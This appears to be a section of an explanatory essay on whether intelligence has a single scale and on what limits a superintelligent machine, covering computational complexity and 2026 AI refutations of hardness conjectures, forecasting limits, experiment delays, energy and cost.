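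However, a group of 20,000 experts is not 20,000 times as intelligent as one expert, and for some tasks numbers are a poor substitute for skill. In 1999, more than 50,000 people voted on moves in a chess game against Kasparov and lost. The standard is also impossible to test literally, since nobody will assign 20,000 experts to a problem for ten years with old computers. Researchers could instead use problems that a large field has already worked on for decades. They can now do this in mathematics, but other fields have fewer problems with answers that are so easy to check.

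### Is there a single scale at all?

All these measures rank minds from less to more capable, and Kelly thinks that is a mistake. He asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus. Squirrels remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but this does not make them cleverer than people overall. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and expects AI to produce many new kinds of thinking rather than more of one kind.

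Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue similarly that AI is likely to remain a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make. Much like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, but they hold that any way of weighting the goals is arbitrary. They also point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially if it has no single scale.

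Which of two systems ranks higher can depend on how much each skill counts. Suppose system A scores 95 in mathematics and 20 in driving, while system B scores 60 and 50. If both skills count equally, A leads by an average of 57.5 to 55. If driving counts twice as much as mathematics, B leads by about 53 to 45, and neither ranking is more correct than the other.

But if system C scores 100 and 60, it beats both A and B however we weight the skills. A machine that was better than people at everything they do would be more intelligent in a meaningful sense, even if nobody could say by how much. Kelly doubts that any single mind could be better at everything, because designs involve trade-offs, and notes that no single machine beats the average human at every physical task. His objection is weaker against a network, which can pass each task to a suitable specialist.

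The many dimensions may also be less independent than Kelly suggests, at least among similar systems. Fogelson and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues, who used scores on many benchmarks to estimate a single underlying ability level for each AI model. This level correlated strongly with the logarithm of training compute, so models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. However, these models are designed and trained in similar ways, and a scale that ranks them sensibly may not work for comparing a model with a person.

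### How much room is there above us?

Some people think that a mind as far above ours as ours is above an ant's may be impossible. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind could. Similarly, a simple computer with enough time and memory can run every program that a supercomputer can. If human minds are universal in this way, machines could have more speed and memory than we do, but they couldn't understand anything that we couldn't in principle understand too.

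In practice, speed and memory can matter a great deal. Alan Turing wrote a chess program before any computer could run it, so he worked out its moves by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes for each. A computer in 2017 would have needed less than five milliseconds per move. To follow a modern program by hand, a person would have to evaluate up to 100,000 positions for every move. At an optimistic one minute per position, a 40-move game would take over seven and a half years without sleep.

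A difference in accuracy can have a similar effect. By the formula for task length, someone who makes a fatal mistake in 5% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of about 14 steps. A machine that makes one in 0.005% of steps has the same chance of finishing about 14,000. This may be only a difference of degree, but the person can't carry out a plan with thousands of dependent steps without a great deal of checking.

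Deutsch may still be right about understanding. Experts at first found the main idea of the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture alien, but they made sense of the proof after several weeks. But understanding a solution is easier than finding it, and mathematicians have no theorem about universal learners like the one about universal computers. People also differ widely in what they manage to learn. If some never master calculus despite years of effort, either not everyone is a universal explainer or universality comes in degrees. If it comes in degrees, a machine might have more of it than we do.

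Yudkowsky has long argued that the whole human range, from the village idiot to Einstein, is a tiny part of the scale of possible minds. One reason is that all human brains have nearly the same design. Another is that, on an evolutionary timescale, our ancestors built civilisations almost as soon as they could. We may therefore be close to the least intelligent creatures able to build one, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were also close to the most intelligent creatures possible. This is a good reason to doubt that humans are at the upper limit of intelligence, but it does not show how far above us that limit is.

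*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) rejects an inference people sometimes make from the similarity of human brains, that AI will pass almost instantly from the level of the least able humans to that of the most able. If a rocket car is slow because its fuel tank is broken, an afternoon's work may make it fast, but this does not help someone who has just built a first rocket car that can barely move. Similarly, less able people may have the same good design as Einstein but more harmful mutations. Grace adds that a dead brain also closely resembles a living one, yet AI was not about to overtake the living when it passed the level of the dead.

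In chess, the human range was wide. AI Impacts estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human. That range covers about 2,080 rating points, and the best programs are now at most about 780 points above its top, though draws may compress the upper part of the scale. Other abilities have followed a different pattern. For example, the leading models improved sharply on ARC-AGI-3 in just eight months. So the width of the human range seems to depend on the task.

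A larger mind might also differ from ours in ways that no score measures. In his 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram uses large neural networks as a guide to what a brain with many more neurons could do. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, while a network can contain millions of patterns that act like concepts, most of them unnamed. Wolfram suggests that a bigger brain could use more concepts, follow more deeply nested sentences and think in more layers of abstraction. It might also control machines too complicated for us. For example, people could not fly quadcopters until computers handled most of the control.

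The essay is speculation, and elephants are a reason for caution, since they have three times as many neurons as we do but apparently no language like ours. Wolfram does not expect every extension to be a new kind of thought. In his experience, most higher abstractions need familiar patterns of reasoning once one understands them. He also argues that many processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only general way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. A bigger brain could find more of the shortcuts that do exist, but would still have to work through the rest.

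## What would limit a machine of any size?

For some problems, an enormous increase in computing power brings only a slight improvement. Suppose a program chooses which packages to load into a van by trying every combination. Each extra package doubles the number of combinations, so a computer 1,000 times as powerful can handle only about ten more packages (2 to the power of 10 is 1,024). A ten-billion-fold increase, which would take about a decade at current growth rates, would add 33 packages.

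More computing power goes much further when the cost rises with a fixed power of the problem's size, n:

| Cost | Largest problem now | With 1,000× compute | With 10 billion× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 100,000 | 1 trillion |
| n² | 100 | 3,162 | 10 million |
| n³ | 100 | 1,000 | 215,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 100 | 110 | 133 |

### Problems that no method can solve quickly

A slow method doesn't show that a problem is hard, because somebody may find a faster one. For a few problems, though, mathematicians have proved that no fast method exists. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time any program needs to play perfect chess on an n-by-n board grows exponentially with n.

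Their theorem is about how the difficulty of chess grows with the size of the board, so it doesn't settle how hard chess is on an ordinary board. But the computer scientist John Tromp estimates that ordinary chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A machine that examined a billion billion positions a second would take about a billion times the age of the universe to get through them all.

Perfect play might not require examining every position. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers in 2007 with about 10¹⁴ calculations, although the game has some 5 × 10²⁰ positions. A program also does not have to play perfectly to beat people, as chess programs have shown for decades. In chess, at least, this limit is far above the human level.

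Most hard problems of practical interest are different, because nobody has proved that they are hard. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains the two main classes of problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly.

Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group requires looking at 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly. But three billion users can form more than 10²²⁰⁰ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one,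 so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

If P equals NP, such a method exists. It could also find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. Most researchers think P and NP differ, but the question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine.

### What the autumn of 2026 changed

Computer scientists have long relied on unproved assumptions about how hard particular problems are. In October 2026, AI systems refuted three of the best-known ones.

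One concerned 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and most experts believed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026, with Josh Alman) presents a method that takes about n¹·⁹⁹⁹² steps. It also lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Even with no extra overhead, the new 3SUM method would save less than 2% of the work on a list of a billion numbers, and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the method to halve the work.

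The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a bolder assumption. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no switches to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three switches. It held that any method needs at least 2 to the power of cn steps, for some fixed positive number c. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic published its own, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the next day. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who say the main ideas are their own but used ChatGPT extensively.

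In OpenAI's method, the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Szeider calculated from the details of the algorithm, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that this has no practical effect, because the method still tries every combination when there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) says the method offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities. The best methods for that problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

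The refutations matter more as a warning about unproved limits. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch published two-year-old notes on why he had believed all three assumptions. His main reason was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed. He now suggests weaker replacements, such as an exponent of 1.5 for 3SUM, and jokes that AI may beat those too. A superintelligence might well find fast methods that people have missed, but it could not find one for perfect play in generalised chess, because a proof rules that out.

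Aaronson lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96% when AI proved that their algebraic counterparts, VP and VNP, differ. Fortnow does not expect AI to settle the question soon, because he thinks it needs new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own. But in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding proofs by itself within five years.

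### Why hard problems are often solvable anyway

A problem can be exponentially hard in the worst case but easy in most cases people care about. A haulage company can make do with a route 1% longer than the shortest. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that existing tools can often solve practical cases of such problems or get close to the best answer. Programs for 3-SAT, for instance, work out a new rule from each dead end so that they don't repeat the mistake. Fortnow expects that OpenAI's new algorithm will never beat them.

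Students now have to go looking for problems that their computers can't solve. Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) compares this to a father trying to teach his daughter how to handle a skid. He took her to a snowy car park and told her to brake hard, but the anti-lock brakes stopped the car before it could skid.

Codebreaking is the main exception, because code designers deliberately choose hard cases. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so adding 33 bits cancels a ten-billion-fold increase in an attacker's computing power. A cleverer attack might avoid searching through the keys, and nobody has proved that the codes in common use are safe from one. In November 2026, rumours spread that Anthropic had found such an attack. Quanta Magazine reports that the company actually announced a way to break a code that is not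 in wide use, on a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

A machine is unlikely to be able to solve everything just by being big, because the computation some problems require grows exponentially with the size of the problem. People face the same limit, so a machine could still be far better than we are at planning, design or proof.

### How far ahead could a machine see?

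In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, a forecast remains useful for about

T = d × log₂(E/e)

days, where e is the error in the starting measurements and E is the error at which the forecast becomes useless. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz compared pairs of similar past weather patterns in 1969 and estimated that very small errors double in about 2.5 days. If a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.25 degrees and becomes useless at 8 degrees, the error can double five times, so the forecast lasts 12.5 days. Measurements ten times as accurate would add only 8.3 days.

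The real atmosphere is probably even less predictable, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. An unnoticed gust can change a thunderstorm within an hour, whereas an error in the position of a large storm system takes days to double. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues ran detailed simulations and found that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days.

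Lorenz also argued that no measurements may be able to extend weather forecasts beyond a certain limit. If instruments that detect features half as large add five days to the forecast, and each further halving adds 63% as much as the one before, even infinitely many halvings would add only 13.5 days in total. Meteorologists usually put the overall limit at about two weeks.

AI has greatly improved forecasts within that limit. Google DeepMind's GenCast, which Ilan Price and colleagues described in *Nature*, beat the leading European forecasting system on 97% of 1,320 measures, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that system, began using its own AI model alongside it and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures.

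One recent experiment challenges the two-week limit. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) took forecasts for 2020 from an AI model called GraphCast. They used the weather that actually followed to adjust the starting conditions and make each forecast as accurate as possible. The average error ten days ahead fell by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

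Nobody could make such a forecast in advance, since it requires knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim take the result to show that better measurements could extend forecasts far beyond two weeks, but the adjustments may partly have made up for GraphCast's faults. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, its error fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked after four days. AI models may also be poorly suited to this question. Selz and Craig (2023) found that one failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so its results wrongly suggested that weather is predictable without limit.

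People with computers can already forecast the weather well about ten days ahead, which is probably close to the limit. The limit is much further away for some other systems. Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years, so astronomers can predict eclipses many centuries ahead.

Poor long-range forecasts also matter less to a machine that can act. A driver can handle gusts of wind by correcting the steering, without predicting each one an hour ahead. A superintelligence that couldn't predict an economy or an epidemic a year ahead might still manage it well by measuring often and responding quickly.

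### Waiting for the results

A mathematician or programmer can often check an idea on a computer within minutes. Other researchers have to wait for cells to grow, crops to ripen or patients to recover. If a ten-year project consists of two years of thinking and eight of waiting, a machine that thinks infinitely fast would still need eight years to finish it.

In drug development, the gains can be uneven. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to design drugs, reported that it found a target for a serious lung disease, and a drug that might act on it, in about 18 months. It was testing the drug in people by early 2022, but did not publish the results of a 12-week trial in 71 patients until June 2025. The drug would still need larger trials before doctors could prescribe it.

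A more intelligent researcher can learn more from each experiment, but only up to a point. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely explanations for a disease, and each experiment gives a yes-or-no answer. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 experiments on average. If a researcher could design experiments that each ruled out half of the remaining explanations, ten would usually be enough, and even a perfect reasoner could not reliably use fewer.

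Genewein and colleagues describe a general version of this limit. Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, would get the highest possible score on his and Legg's measure of intelligence. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but its mathematics shows the least data any system could need. Even AIXI has to observe its environment before it can know how to act there.

A machine could also save time by choosing better drugs to test. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients. If AI raised this to one in two, companies would get five times as many successful drugs from the same number of trials, although each trial would take as long as before. Running trials side by side would save time too.

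Simulations can replace some experiments altogether, but they are most trustworthy where people already know a lot. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, and working out just one in a laboratory can take months or years. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had already found. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies largely on simulations to check that its weapons would still work, but its weapons laboratories have data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions.

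A machine would therefore wait about as long as a person for a single slow experiment. But how much is learned from it depends on the experimenter, and today's researchers probably learn far less than is possible.

### Energy, heat and money

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, uses 700 watts to perform about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Carlsmith's best guess is that this rate is enough to match a brain. By that rough comparison, the chip needs 35 times as much energy as a brain for the same work.

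But a company can supply far more energy to a data centre than a person can get from food. Epoch AI projected in late 2025 that five American AI data centres would each reach a gigawatt in 2026, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Even if half of that power went to cooling and other equipment, a gigawatt could run about 700,000 H100s. Energy therefore limits how many machines companies can run, but that limit allows far more computing power than one brain has.

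Physics also sets a minimum for the heat that computation produces. In 1961, Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

k × T × ln 2

joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses some 240 million times as much energy per operation. Even if each operation has to erase 1,000 bits, that leaves room for chips to become more than 200,000 times as efficient. In principle, a computer that never erased anything could avoid the minimum altogether.

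Landauer's limit would still stop a machine from trying every 256-bit key. If each attempt erased a single bit at room temperature, the search would use the entire output of the Sun for more than 10²² years.

Money will probably run short much sooner. If companies spent half a trillion dollars on AI hardware in one year and increased that about 2.5-fold every year, after six years their annual spending would be about $120 trillion, roughly the world's yearly economic output. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a new factory takes years to build.

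Progress could continue after investment stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of running a given AI system at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual drop, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years. However, more capable systems might need so much more computing power that their cost would fall more slowly or even rise.

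Other practical obstacles, such as delays between distant computers, the effort of coordinating agents and the shortage of human text, can slow progress. None of them is a reason to expect machines to stop improving near the level of a single person.

### Does the environment limit intelligence?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who later created the ARC tests, argued in 2017 that a larger brain would not achieve much by itself because intelligence depends so heavily on its surroundings. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he points out that a brain develops for a particular body and way of life, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not even keep the animal alive. Like the researchers who study culture, he locates much of human intelligence outside the brain, in language, books and computers.

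Chollet adds that people with extremely high IQs rarely make great discoveries. He argues that if brain power were the main obstacle, they should be solving problems no one else can. He concludes that their circumstances hold them back, and that a machine much smarter than its surroundings would be limited in the same way.

Yudkowsky replied later that year that a rich environment is not enough by itself, as apes raised among humans show. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah, yet people have used them to build space probes, which suggests that adapting to one environment can produce abilities that work well in others. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which took only a few days to surpass human players.

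Go is an easy case for Yudkowsky because its rules are the whole environment, and a computer can simulate it perfectly. Chollet's argument is stronger in medicine or physics, where a machine would have to wait for experiments as people do. The evidence from IQ is weaker than it looks, because people with very high scores are so rare that most discoveries could come from others even if the scores mattered a great deal. A long-running American study has followed children who scored in the top 1% on mathematics tests at about 13. Those near the top of this group later earned more patents and published more scientific papers than those near the bottom.

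A machine's environment would also differ from a person's. Genewein and colleagues expect that an advanced AI could operate many kinds of robots and instruments, including large swarms spread over long distances. Its copies could work in many places at once, whereas each of the gifted people Chollet describes has one body and one career.

An intelligent system can also improve its surroundings. Even a superintelligence in 1600 could not have found Jupiter's moons if it relied on people's naked eyes, but it could have told those people how to make a telescope from lenses that spectacle makers already sold. The first patent application for a telescope came eight years later.
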